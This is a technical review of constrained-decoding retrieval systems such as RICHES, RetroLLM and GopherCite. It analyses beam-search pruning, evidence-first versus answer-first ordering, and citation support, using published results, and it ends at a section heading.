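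The first term on the right averages the logarithm of the chance that a document with a given opening is in the collection. The second is the logarithm of the same chance for all permitted openings together. If the collection contains the same share of the relevant material for every opening, the two terms are equal and the error is zero. The error arises when the model scores openings equally but the collection contains different shares of the relevant material for each.

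Wu and colleagues prove that, for a large vocabulary, the error is at least about

$$\frac{0.05\,A}{p}, \qquad A = \left(\mathbb{E}_{d_1}\left[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d P(d \mid d_1)^2}\,\right]\right)^2$$

Here $A$ measures how concentrated relevance is in a few documents. The sum inside the root is the Simpson index, the chance that two relevance-weighted random draws from the documents with the same opening pick the same document. If relevance is spread evenly over $N$ documents per opening, $A$ is $1/N$ and the bound becomes $0.05/(pN)$, where $pN$ is the expected number of those documents in the collection. The bound is 0.0005 when $pN$ is 100 and 0.05 when it is 1.

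The even case also shows where the 0.05 comes from:

1. If the collection holds $\mu = pN$ documents per opening on average, the number for any one opening typically varies by about $\sqrt{\mu}$.
2. About 16% of openings have at least $\sqrt{\mu}$ more documents than the average.
3. The model gives all openings an equal share, so it underestimates the combined share of that 16% by at least about $0.16/\sqrt{\mu}$.
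4. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least twice the square of such a gap, which is about $0.05/\mu$.

The error is worse when the relevance behind an opening is concentrated in a few documents, because the opening's value can then depend on whether the collection contains one particular document. In simulations with a vocabulary of 1,024 and documents of three tokens, the divergence was about 0.19 when relevance was spread almost evenly, and about 6 when nearly all the relevance behind each opening lay in one document. The proof doesn't cover the most concentrated cases. Relevance tends to be concentrated for factual questions, since few passages contain the answer.

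In this part of the analysis, Wu and colleagues consider beam search without the constraint. All documents with the same opening form a branch, and the probability of the opening is the sum of the probabilities of everything in its branch. Beam search keeps the branches with the largest sums, but a user wants the best individual documents. The search can therefore drop an excellent document whose branch has a mediocre sum.

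One simulation shows how easily this happens. Each branch has about 33.5 million documents. An irrelevant document scores at most 2.7, while a relevant one scores about 5,400, or 2,000 times as much. But the scores of the irrelevant documents in a branch add up to about 39.4 million, and the totals of two branches typically differ by about 5,200 by chance alone. A relevant document therefore raises its branch's total by only about as much as this chance difference. Roughly 15% of irrelevant branches beat another irrelevant branch by that margin, and because irrelevant branches vastly outnumber relevant ones, these high-scoring ones fill many of the places in the beam.

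The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that there are $\lambda k$ relevant documents scattered over $k$ branches, with $\lambda$ much smaller than 1, and that the search keeps the $\lambda k$ branches with the largest sums. Then, with high probability, the top branch is relevant, but the share of relevant branches that the search keeps is at most

$$0.5 + \max\left(0.65 - \frac{0.15}{\lambda},\; 0\right)$$

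This value is one half for $\lambda$ below about 0.23. In the simulations, the search kept about half the relevant branches when $\lambda$ was small, and the top branch was always relevant. Someone who checked only the first result would find no errors, but the system would fail on a question that needed several passages.

The figure of one half depends on the construction, in which a relevant document counts for about as much as the random variation between branches. When Wu and colleagues made the relevant documents stand out more, recall rose to 100% within a narrow range. More concentrated relevance helps beam search but also increases the error from the constraint, so training a model to give sharper judgements doesn't remove both problems.

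Wu and colleagues then measured the loss from beam search on a real collection, MS MARCO, using codes from an existing retrieval system. The first code has 256 possible values, so the first step has 256 branches. For each query, they scored passages with a strong ranking model and treated the 50 highest-scoring passages as the relevant ones. They then summed the scores in each branch and kept the 50 branches with the largest sums.

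| Queries | Relevant branches kept (%) | Top branch relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 (43 queries) | 53.7 | 69.8 |
| TREC 2020 (54 queries) | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| MS MARCO development set (about 7,000) | 67.5 | 90.5 |

Choosing 50 branches at random would keep about 20% of the relevant ones. Ranking by sums keeps far more, but it still loses between a third and nearly half of them at the first step, even though the same scores define relevance and guide the search.

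These percentages don't predict how a system that copies sentences will perform. The ranking model scored only 10,000 passages per query, and Wu and colleagues filled in low values for the other 8.8 million. The codes were also designed for this collection, which probably makes the search easier than on an unfamiliar one. The theory assumes documents of equal length and a collection sampled at random, and it doesn't cover how the two errors interact.

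Constrained search could work better or worse on free text than on document identifiers. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and any real collection contains only a tiny share of the texts they can form. Wu and colleagues expect the constraint to cause a large error when the share is that small. But they assume that each document has a single identifier, whereas a decoder with an FM-index can enter the same passage at many points. RetroLLM's plain constrained search also had this advantage, and its first piece of evidence was still wrong for most questions.

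### Signs of the failure in logs

The failure is rarely visible in the final answer, so a log should record every beam with its source document and, after each token, the number of places in the collection that match the text generated so far. For test questions with a known good passage, the log can show the step at which that passage dropped out of the beam.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
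|---|---|---|
| A relevant opening, then text on another subject | The beam dropped the right passage, and the words it kept occur only in unrelated documents | The subject of the text when the number of matches falls to one |
| Beams that differ by only a few words | All of them are following the same document | The source of each beam, and the diversity settings |
| Repeated names, or evidence that stops in mid-sentence | The decoder has reached a title or the end of a passage and has few tokens to choose from | The original text on both sides of the copied string |
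| A year in answer to "who", or an answer that the evidence doesn't contain | The evidence is irrelevant, and the model has picked out a stray detail or answered from memory | The model's answer to the same question with no evidence |

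## Requiring the evidence before the answer

In the search that returned "Roger Maris" for a question about the first Nobel prize in physics, the model copied its evidence before writing its answer. An engineer can also have the model answer first and find a quotation afterwards. A language model computes each token from the text before it, so the evidence can influence the answer only if it comes first.

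### What the order changes

Call the question $q$, the answer $a$ and the evidence $e$. The probability of the output then depends on the order as follows:

| Order | Probability of the output | What the answer can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | $P(a \mid q)$ | The question |
| Answer, then evidence | $P(a \mid q)\,P(e \mid a, q)$ | The question |
| Evidence, then answer | $P(e \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, e)$ | The question and the evidence |

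If the last two products come from one consistent distribution, both equal $P(a, e \mid q)$. The order would make no difference for an ideal model that sampled complete outputs without a constraint. It matters in practice because a decoder chooses the early tokens before it computes the later ones, and because the constraint applies only to the evidence. Once the model has written its answer, blocking tokens in the evidence can't change that answer.

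In an example with invented numbers, the model is asked when the Arden bridge opened. From its training, it gives 1929 a probability of 0.6 and the right year, 1931, a probability of 0.3. If it answers first, it will usually write "1929". No line in the collection contains that year, so nothing it copies next can support the answer. A wrong answer that does occur in the collection is more dangerous. If the model writes "1974", it is likely to quote the line about repairs because that line contains the same year, and the reader gets a false answer with a matching source.

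Now suppose the model writes the evidence first. It copies the line about the opening with a probability of 0.8 and the line about repairs with 0.2. After the first, it answers "1931" with a probability of 0.95, and after the second it falls back on its memory, at 0.3. The total probability of an answer is a sum over the evidence the model might copy:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_e P(e \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, e)$$

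For 1931 this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, up from 0.3.

Either factor can remove the benefit of requiring evidence. If the evidence doesn't affect the model's answer, 1931 has a probability of 0.3 after every line, so the total stays at 0.3. If the search picks the line about repairs 80% of the time, and the model then usually answers "1974" and gives 1931 a probability of only 0.1, the total is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27, which is lower than with no evidence.

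An output that gives its answer first is committed to that answer, but the system may still be able to choose a different one. If a beam holds both "1929" and "1931", the search can still rank them by the evidence that follows each. A program can also generate several complete outputs and choose among them.

### RICHES: keyword, quotation, answer

RICHES, from 2024, puts the evidence before the answer. Jain and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now old, without further training. The prompt contains an instruction and three worked examples. In one example, the question is when France adopted its national anthem. The output starts with a keyword, "French national anthem", and a fact between the markers « and ». Next come a narrower keyword, "La Marseillaise adoption", the fact that France adopted the song in 1795, and finally the answer, 1795. The model writes the keywords and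 the answer freely because the constraint applies only from the opening marker to the closing one.

The keywords can help the model recover from a poor quotation. When asked when the United States started using the death penalty, it first copied a fact about the penalty's return in 1976. It then wrote the keyword "First execution in the United States", copied a fact about an execution at Jamestown in 1608, and answered "1608".

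Jain and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which here scores how closely the answer matches a reference. They measured support with AutoAIS, in which a classifier scores from 0 to 1 whether the copied evidence entails a sentence stating that the model's answer is the answer to the question. The free keywords don't count as evidence. The table gives the average AutoAIS score as a percentage.

| System, on Natural Questions | F1 | AutoAIS |
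|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, evidence invented by the model | 41.4 | – |
| RICHES | 40.2 | 59.2 |
| Dense retriever, one passage | 41.9 | 48.7 |
| Dense retriever, two single facts | 36.6 | 63.2 |
| Dense retriever, repeated searches | 34.4 | 66.8 |
| RICHES with a larger model | 46.7 | 59.6 |

Taking the evidence from the collection instead of inventing it lowered F1 by 1.2 points, but it lets a reader look up the facts RICHES gives. Invented evidence has no source document to check. Both runs put the evidence before the answer, so this comparison tests the effect of the constraint, not the order.

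In the dense-retriever rows, a separate search model with 11 billion parameters found the text, and the smaller PaLM 2 model answered from it. Jain and colleagues conclude that RICHES trades some support for higher accuracy. That is true when the retriever returned single facts, but when it returned whole passages, it was slightly more accurate than RICHES and its answers had less support. The accuracy figures also aren't quite comparable, because the prompt for answering from the retriever's text included an instruction to reply "Cannot answer" when the text was irrelevant, and RICHES had no such instruction.

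The larger model scored 6.5 points higher on F1 but only 0.4 points higher on AutoAIS, so its answers were more accurate but hardly better supported by evidence.

RICHES did better on HotpotQA, whose questions need two facts. Its F1 was 41.0 and its AutoAIS 36.5, compared with 34.2 and 30.9 for repeated searches with a model of the same size. The paper's headline gain of 15 points on HotpotQA relies on the larger PaLM 2 model, which the baseline didn't use.

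**Beam size.** The search had to be good before evidence-first answering was any use:

| Score | Beam of 1 | Beam of 5 | Beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 19.3 | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| AutoAIS | 26.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 |

With a beam of one, F1 was less than half the 41.4 that the model reached with invented evidence. Genuine text from a poor search harmed the answers far more than invented text did, as in the Arden calculation, where the search favoured the wrong line.

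Small rewordings of the same keyword can fill a wide beam, so RICHES decodes free text greedily and uses the full beam only for copied text. Without this change, adding keywords lowered F1 from 37.9 to 36.9 and AutoAIS from 57.5 to 51.5. With it, the scores rose to the 40.2 and 59.2 shown in the table.

A single fact worked best as the retrieval key, the string the decoder must reproduce to point to a document. The first result was correct for 33.9% of questions when the key was a fact, compared with 20.6% for a sentence, 19.5% for a title and 19.0% for a paragraph.

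A question about the television series *Full House* shows why. It asks for the name of DJ's boyfriend, and Wikipedia's sentence begins "The last main character added was Steve Hale", an opening that the question does not make likely. The index of facts has "Steve Hale was D.J.'s boyfriend in seasons six and seven", which is about the right relation throughout. But its first two words are the answer, and Jain and colleagues point out that the model must already have the name to start copying. The model therefore still commits to an answer before generating any supporting evidence, even though the output puts the evidence first.

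A small language model rewrote the Wikipedia passages as 256 million separate facts averaging 11 words. The constraint guarantees a match only with these generated facts, not with Wikipedia's own text. Jain and colleagues attribute one of the failures they show to a wrongly generated fact about the coach of the Ottawa Senators.

### One corrected answer and one useless quotation

When asked who played Ben Stone in *Law and Order*, the model without the constraint answered Jerry Orbach. With the constraint, it copied "Ben Stone was played by Michael Moriarty", which is correct. Both outputs begin with "Ben Stone was played by", after which the constraint forced the model to take the name from the collection. A forced continuation also produced Washington in the example about capitals, but there the opening, "The capital of", did not specify the country. "Ben Stone was played by" specifies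 both the character and the relation, so any accurate continuation answers the question.

When asked how old a person must be to buy a BB gun, RICHES copied "18 years of age or older." The string is in the index, but it doesn't mention guns or buying, and it could come from a rule about voting or jury service. The prompt included an instruction to copy complete sentences with all the context needed, but the constraint doesn't enforce it.

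Jain and colleagues classify this as a search failure: the right fact was in the index, but the decoder didn't produce it. Of the 50 failures they inspected, 52% were of this type. Another 40% came from the index, which either lacked the fact or stored it without its context, as in "A total of 35 episodes were produced." The other 8% were attribution failures, in which the model went beyond partial evidence. The table of percentages is labelled HotpotQA, although the failures they print look like Natural Questions queries.

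The 8% amounts to four cases, all from questions that RICHES failed, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model disregards its evidence, which can also happen when it appears to succeed. For instance, the paper presents the question "who had a baby at 100 in the bible" as a good example of keywords guiding the search. RICHES copied one fact giving Sarah's age as 90 when Isaac was born and another giving Abraham's as 100, but still answered "Sarah and Abraham".

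### When the passages are already in the input

In a retrieve-then-read system, an answer-first model answers after reading some passages but before picking out the part it relies on.

GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built on a model with 280 billion parameters, writes the claim first, then a document title and a quotation. With $c$ for the documents in the input, the factorisation is

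$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(a \mid q, c)\,P(e \mid a, q, c)$$

Menick and colleagues see advantages in putting the answer before the evidence, because a program can then score the answer without its evidence, or supply a claim and have the model find a quotation for it. A constraint on the model's output keeps the quotation exact. After a short round of training, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time even without that constraint.

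GopherCite makes up for the early commitment by writing many candidate outputs from different documents, from which a second model, trained on human ratings, picks one. Raters found the chosen answer both plausible and supported for 80% of questions in a filtered part of Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues state that they don't try to ensure that the quotation is the reason for the claim. Checking this requires separate tests.

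Current models are good at copying quotations after a claim, but many quote too little text to support it fully. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of heart and diabetes guidelines and 222 synthetic clinical questions. The models had to follow each claim with a short exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%.

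In one case, Claude advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the passage it quoted as evidence recommended aspirin without the starting time. Most of the shortfall came from details like this, which appeared in the answer but not in the quotation. When another model searched the sections Claude had read, it found enough of the missing evidence to raise the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the claims were therefore grounded in the input, and improving the quotations would have helped more than improving the answers. Explicitly asking for quotations that cover every point improved most models' results, though a gap remained.

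Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, also put the quotation after the claim and compared ways of making it exact. They scored the overlap between the quoted text and reference evidence. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 12.80 with instructions alone and 55.11 with a constraint. It scored 61.87 when it could misquote and the program then replaced its quotation with the closest matching text from the document. But on biomedical questions, both methods lowered the score of a second model, Gemma 3, from 28.84 to about 21.

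A quotation can also be part of the answer itself. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an opening square bracket restricts the model to continuous text from the supplied passages. A closing bracket, which the model may write at any step, lifts the restriction. The system is intended for aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrase of the manual may not count as compliance. In technical fields, earlier systems that mix free and quoted text copied under 40% of their quotations exactly, while this one copied nearly all of them exactly. But the model chooses where a quotation starts and ends, so it could write "The bridge at Arden opened in" freely and then quote "1974" from the line about repairs.

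*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order by having the model select evidence before it writes. The model copies relevant spans from the documents, groups them by planned sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. The spans used for a sentence become its citation.

They compared this with a model that wrote its text and cited whole documents in the same run. Human raters judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence:

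| Task | Method | Sentences supported (%) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Cite while writing | 87.6 | 59 |
| Long answers | Select first | 94.4 | 35 |
| Summaries | Cite while writing | 89.3 | 47 |
| Summaries | Select first | 79.9 | 22 |

Selecting evidence first consistently saves time, but it raises support on some tasks and lowers it on others. The methods also differ in citation length, not only in order. In the automatic evaluation of long answers, citations averaged 48 tokens with selection first and 2,153 without it. A short span is quick to check, but a sentence can more easily go beyond it. About 42% of the sentences that raters rejected had partial support, and the missing details were often in the text around the selected span. Claude's quotations also left out such details when they came after its claims, so selecting evidence first doesn't fix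 the problem.

In *Ground Every Sentence*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) have the model alternate between references and claims, starting with a reference. The version published in 2025 reports a citation accuracy of 90%. Yeginbergen and colleagues use this method as a baseline but describe it as writing each claim before its evidence, so their figures for it can't show which order is better.

*REFACT* (2026) brings the evidence into the model's reasoning. Its prompt requires an exact quotation before every claim that the supplied facts can back. The sentence must continue after the quotation with a phrase such as "which tells me", so the model has to explain how the quotation supports the claim, and a reader can check the explanation.

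### Quotation in deployed systems

Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models covers both gathering evidence before answering and gathering it afterwards. For inputs of more than 20,000 tokens, *Reduce hallucinations* recommends having the model extract exact quotations before it starts the task. In a sample prompt for reviewing a privacy policy, Anthropic instructs the model to base its analysis only on those quotations, or to state "No relevant quotes found" if there are none.

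Another sample prompt starts with a draft press release. The model looks for a quotation to support each claim and removes any claim for which it finds none. This lets missing evidence change the text, which an answer-first system otherwise doesn't allow. The check works only if the model rejects quotations that merely share words with the claim.

A prompt cannot guarantee that a model copies quotes exactly. Anthropic's *Cite your sources* gives a similar quotes-first prompt but recommends the company's built-in citation feature instead. That feature ensures that every citation it returns is valid, although the cited text may still not support the claim. *New Anthropic API Aims for Higher AI Accuracy*, a trade-press article on the launch, describes the feature's output as references to "exact sentences and passages". Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output tokens, which suggests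 that a program inserts it from the document and the model only points to it.

### Experiments on the order itself

There seems to be no clean published test of whether evidence should come before or after the answer. The nearest is an experiment on Thai law by Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to write its reasoning, then an answer, then its citations. They then retrained it with the citations before the answer and all other settings unchanged.

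In the results below, citation F1 compares the cited sections of law with the correct ones. Coverage is how much of the reference answer the model's answer includes, and consistency is the share of answers that don't contradict the reference answer. GPT-4o judged both coverage and consistency.

| Measure | Commercial law, answer first | Commercial law, citations first | Tax law, answer first | Tax law, citations first |
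|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation F1 | 0.702 | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.217 |
| Coverage | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.277 |
| Consistency | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.600 | 0.533 |

Putting citations before the answer did worse than putting them after it on every measure except coverage in tax law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that writing the answer first may help the model gather what it needs before listing its sources.

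The result is a reason not to assume that evidence-first is always better, but it applies poorly to quotation. The citations identify sections of law without quoting them, so placing them first gives the model no legal text to use in its answer. In both formats, the model reasons before giving either the citations or the answer, and it may have settled on an answer during that reasoning. The drop of 0.067 in consistency on the tax questions is also weak evidence, because the spread across three rounds of generation was 0.04–0.05, and this doesn't include variation from repeated training.

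*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares whole systems that cite while writing with systems that add citations after a draft. Tests on four datasets showed a trade-off between how much of the text has citations and how many of the citations are correct. Search quality mattered most under both approaches.

In *VeriCite* (2025), which combines the two orders, the model drafts an answer, separately selects supporting evidence, and writes a final answer from both. Removing either the draft or the selected evidence substantially lowered the final answer's correctness and affected the citations less. Removing the step that checks whether the evidence entails each statement severely damaged the citations but left correctness almost unchanged.

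It would take little work to test whether putting the evidence first reduces unsupported answers in constrained search. RICHES takes its format from three worked examples, so an engineer could move the answer line above the quotations in each one and keep the model, index and beam size the same. Raters could then judge both sets of answers against the quotations.

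## Steering the decoder towards relevant evidence

An engineer who finds false pruning in the logs can try several remedies. Allocating the beam differently adds almost no computation. Narrowing the set of documents before the decoder copies anything requires an extra search. Scoring the text that follows each token requires another model, but it brought the largest gain in RetroLLM's tests.

### Spending the beam on copied text

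In RICHES, rewordings of one keyword, such as "Arden bridge opening" and "opening of the Arden bridge", can crowd different quotations out of the beam. Jain and colleagues avoid this with an adaptive beam, decoding the keywords greedily and using the full beam only for copied text.

The gain on Natural Questions also appeared on HotpotQA. There, adding keywords with an ordinary beam lowered F1 from 39.2 to 38.4 and AutoAIS from 33.9 to 32.3, while adding them with the adaptive beam raised the scores to 41.0 and 36.5. Jain and colleagues give no result for the adaptive beam without keywords, so the gain may depend on combining the two.

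The change adds no component and no model calls, so it is the natural first step. Its drawback is that every candidate has the same first keyword, because decoding starts from one empty output and free text never branches. If that keyword is "Arden ferry", every candidate searches for the ferry until a later keyword corrects the search. Even with the adaptive beam, about half of the failures that Jain and colleagues inspected were search failures.

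A wider beam is just as easy to set up but takes longer to run. Mekonnen and colleagues measured 47 milliseconds of decoding per query with a beam size of 10 and 269 milliseconds with a beam size of 100, for identifiers of only eight codes. A 40-token quotation takes five times as many steps. Running the model takes most of that time. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a search system for scientific papers that uses 50 beams and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so it masks about 6.4 million scores at every step. Looking up the permitted tokens still takes negligible time compared with running the model.

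### Narrowing the documents before copying

RetroLLM's preliminary experiment showed that the decoder finds better evidence when the index holds only relevant documents. Sometimes an engineer can rule out some irrelevant documents in advance. The advertising system in *GPR* (2025) builds a prefix tree for each user from attributes such as age and gender, so the decoder can reach only advertisements meant for that user. A search through repair manuals could use the product's model number in the same way.

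Most questions come with no such filter, so the system has to predict which documents matter. RetroLLM does this in four steps.

The model writes up to five clues, usually one to three, which are short phrases it expects to find in relevant documents. The index of the whole collection constrains these phrases. For the question about the man behind The Chipmunks, the only clue was "The Chipmunks". A short phrase is safer to copy from a large collection than a sentence because it gives the decoder fewer chances to drift.

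**Scoring documents by those clues.** The FM-index already holds the counts for this step. If the collection has $N$ documents, and clue $c_i$ occurs $\mathrm{CF}$ times in total, in $\mathrm{DF}$ documents, and $\mathrm{TF}$ times in document $d$, the document's score is

$$S(d) = \sum_i \left(\log \frac{N}{\mathrm{CF}(c_i)} + \log \frac{N}{\mathrm{DF}(c_i)}\right) \log\big(1 + \mathrm{TF}(c_i, d)\big)$$

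Rare clues therefore count for more. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains "Arden" 100 times, in 50 documents, and "bridge" 100,000 times, in 40,000 documents. With natural logarithms, their weights are 19.1 and 5.5. A document that contains "Arden" once scores 13.2, while one that contains "bridge" five times scores 9.9.

**Adding clues from a separate retriever.** Two or three phrases may miss good documents, so Li and colleagues also run SPLADE-v3, a sparse retriever that gives each word in its vocabulary a weight for the question. The eight highest-weighted words become extra clues. SPLADE-v3 also returns its own ranked list of documents.

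**Combining the two lists.** A document at rank $r_1$ in the list from the model's clues and rank $r_2$ in the retriever's list scores

$$\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{2}{r_2}$$

A document missing from a list gets no score from that list. The highest-scoring documents become the candidates, and the decoder can then copy evidence only from their separate indexes.

The weights in this formula heavily favour the retriever. Its top document scores at least 2, and any other document scores at most 1 + 2/2 = 2, so the retriever's first choice always comes first or ties for first. The model's clues can change only the rest of the list.

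### Scoring the text ahead

Even within relevant documents, the decoder can choose an opening that leads to irrelevant text, because it chooses without access to what follows. RetroLLM therefore estimates how relevant the upcoming text is. The program finds every place where a clue occurs in the candidate documents, cuts out a window of text around it and merges overlapping windows. A reranker, a model that reads a question and a text together, then scores each window for relevance to the question.

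When the decoder chooses a token, it adds the window scores to the model's logits:

$$\tilde{\ell}(t) = \begin{cases} \ell(t) + \lambda \max_{w \in W_t} S(w) & \text{if token } t \text{ is permitted} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell(t)$ is the model's logit for token $t$, $W_t$ is the set of windows that the token can lead into, $S(w)$ is a window's score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. Li and colleagues use $\lambda = 100$.

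The question about the capital of France shows the effect. After "The capital", the model prefers "of", which leads to the sentence about Washington, over "city", which leads to the one about Paris. Suppose the logits are 4.2 and 2.0, and the reranker gives the sentence about America 0.3 and the sentence about France 0.9:

| λ | Adjusted logit of "of" | Adjusted logit of "city" | Probability of "city" |
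|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 17% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 11.0 | 98% |
| 100 | 34.2 | 92.0 | Almost 100% |

At $\lambda = 100$, a difference of 0.022 between the two window scores would be enough to cancel the model's preference for "of". This bonus overrides the model's own preferences, unlike the corrections for renormalisation, which restored them.

If scores run from 0 to 1, as in this example, the reranker largely determines which window the decoder copies from. At the first decoding step, every token in the best window gets the same bonus, and tokens found only elsewhere get less. The model's own logits then determine where in the window copying starts, which can be in the middle of a sentence. For the Chipmunks question, the evidence began "1972), better known by the stage name David Seville". The rest of the passage supports the answer, but the man's real name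 is missing.

After each piece of evidence, the model writes either a separator, which starts another piece, or a closing marker, which switches the constraint off. It then answers freely, with its clues and evidence in its context. Li and colleagues allow up to five pieces of evidence for questions that need one fact and up to ten for questions that need several.

The model learns when to stop from its training examples. Li and colleagues built each example by cutting off the reranker's ordered list of evidence after the first piece that answered the question. The training targets therefore include any irrelevant evidence ranked above that piece, and the model learns to keep copying until it reaches something useful.

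### What each part of RetroLLM contributes

Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. In the table, "trained" covers Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose training questions the model had seen, and "new" covers PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Version | Accuracy, trained | F1, trained | Accuracy, new | F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RetroLLM | 66.0 | 56.6 | 57.3 | 39.6 |
| No clues from the model | 60.6 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 38.1 |
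| No clues from the retriever | 49.6 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 35.4 |
| No look-ahead windows | 44.3 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 33.8 |
| No constraint | 41.6 | 43.0 | 31.6 | 28.1 |
| Plain constrained search | 27.2 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 20.7 |

The full system, the version with no constraint and the plain constrained search all write evidence before the answer, but their accuracy on the trained sets was 66.0%, 41.6% and 27.2%, so the order alone can't explain the differences. Plain constrained search gave the model genuine text that was usually irrelevant, and the answers were less accurate than when the model made up its evidence. The full system used the same kind of constraint, but its search found relevant text, and its accuracy was 24.4 points higher than with no constraint.

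Narrowing the documents wasn't enough by itself. Without the look-ahead windows, it raised accuracy on the trained sets by only 2.7 points over the version with no constraint, and F1 was practically equal. On the new sets, narrowing raised accuracy by 9.3 points, probably because the model had less useful knowledge in memory.

### How much of the work the retriever and reranker do

RetroLLM still appears to depend on a separate retriever, although Li and colleagues present it as removing the need for one. In their ablation, removing the language model's clues lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the trained sets and 0.9 on the new ones. Removing the retriever's clues lowered it by 16.4 and 13.2 points, and removing the windows, and with them the reranker, lowered it by 21.7 and 16.4. The retriever and reranker therefore matter far more than the language model's own attempt at retrieval. Li and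 colleagues concede part of this in their limitations, writing that the system still needs the extra clues to perform well.

Their tests with smaller language models support the same conclusion. On PopQA, replacing the 7-billion-parameter Mistral with a 1-billion-parameter Llama lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, from 65.7% to 63.3%, and F1 by 10.1 points, from 43.0 to 32.9. The smaller model wrote worse answers, but the system still found the right string almost as often.

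Retrieval results are close to those of ordinary search. The percentages below are for questions where the first result, or any of the first five, counted as correct:

| System | One fact needed, first result | One fact needed, first five | Several facts needed, first result | Several facts needed, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE-v3 alone | 50.6 | 69.7 | 27.5 | 42.9 |
| E5, a dense retriever | 54.3 | 74.3 | 26.9 | 45.9 |
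| RetroLLM | 56.6 | 67.9 | 29.3 | 49.6 |

RetroLLM's lead over E5 on the first result may be smaller than it looks, because E5's average appears to contain an error. On Natural Questions, E5 led 55.7 to 51.6. However, RetroLLM returns fewer results, 3.3 on average for questions that need one fact, and each is usually a few sentences instead of a 100-word passage. Matching a retriever with less text is an achievement, even if RetroLLM's text comes from a retriever and a reranker.

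A comparison with an ordinary retrieve-then-read system would settle whether the decoder improves retrieval, but that experiment is missing. The ordinary system would use SPLADE-v3, the same reranker and the same trained Mistral model, and would read the best windows instead of copying them. If it answered as well, the decoder would contribute only the exact quotation and the choice of when to stop.

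### RetroLLM against retrieve-then-read

Li and colleagues compared RetroLLM with six retrieve-then-read systems, all of which used E5. The table shows the best score that any of the six reached on each question set:

| Question set | Accuracy, best of six | Accuracy, RetroLLM | F1, best of six | F1, RetroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52.4 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 49.8 |
| TriviaQA | 71.0 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
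| HotpotQA | 37.8 | 61.9 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| PopQA | 59.8 | 65.7 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.7 | 48.9 | 32.4 | 36.2 |

The accuracy gains are large, but the F1 gains are mostly modest. The F1 gain on Natural Questions is 1.4 points, much of which could be due to chance, and RetroLLM is 4.5 points behind on PopQA. Accuracy in such tests usually means that the reference answer appears in the output, so extra text can raise it but not lower it, whereas F1 penalises extra words.

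In another experiment, Li and colleagues raised the evidence limit on PopQA from one piece to ten. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 68.5%, but F1 fell from 44.2 to 42.7. With more evidence, the answers contained the right string more often but were no closer to the reference. (The paper's table lists these figures under HotpotQA, but its HotpotQA and PopQA columns appear to be swapped, since they match the main results only when exchanged.)

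Differences in training also complicate the comparison. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RetroLLM on question sets containing about 248,000 training questions in total, whereas five of the six methods compared with it used the same Mistral model with instructions only. Some of RetroLLM's advantage on the first three sets may come from training on similar questions.

RetroLLM takes 786 milliseconds per question, compared with 582 for the simplest retrieve-then-read system and between 1,842 and 3,269 for the more elaborate ones that Li and colleagues timed. It processes about a third as many tokens as the simplest system, 315 against 919, but is slower because it generates 297 of them one by one, and copying a passage this way takes longer than reading it. An engineer also has to maintain the retriever, the reranker and an index for every document.

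None of these tables measures support. For that, someone has to read the outputs.

### Reading one output: "Ronnie Rocket"

Li and colleagues show the system's full output for the question "Where was the director of film Ronnie Rocket born?" The system correctly answered "Missoula, Montana". David Lynch planned *Ronnie Rocket* but never made it.

Several of the copied extracts are about the project, and one says that Lynch wanted to direct it. Others seem to have been copied because they contain the word "Rocket". One gives Bangor, Maine, as the birthplace of a man with that surname. Another is about the Danish director Refn, who was born in Copenhagen and co-founded a company named Space Rocket Nation. The last extract includes the words "Although born in Missoula, Montana, Lynch".

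The output supports the answer, but no single extract is enough. The last one doesn't mention the film, so a reader has to combine it with an earlier extract that links Lynch to *Ronnie Rocket*, and ignore two other birthplaces. The model learned this pattern from its training data, where irrelevant pieces came first and the useful one came last. The look-ahead bonus favoured text that looked relevant to a question about a director, a birthplace and a rocket, and the passage about Refn fits all three.

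A system could show only the extracts that the answer depends on. RetroLLM doesn't mark which ones those are.

### Looking ahead with document identifiers

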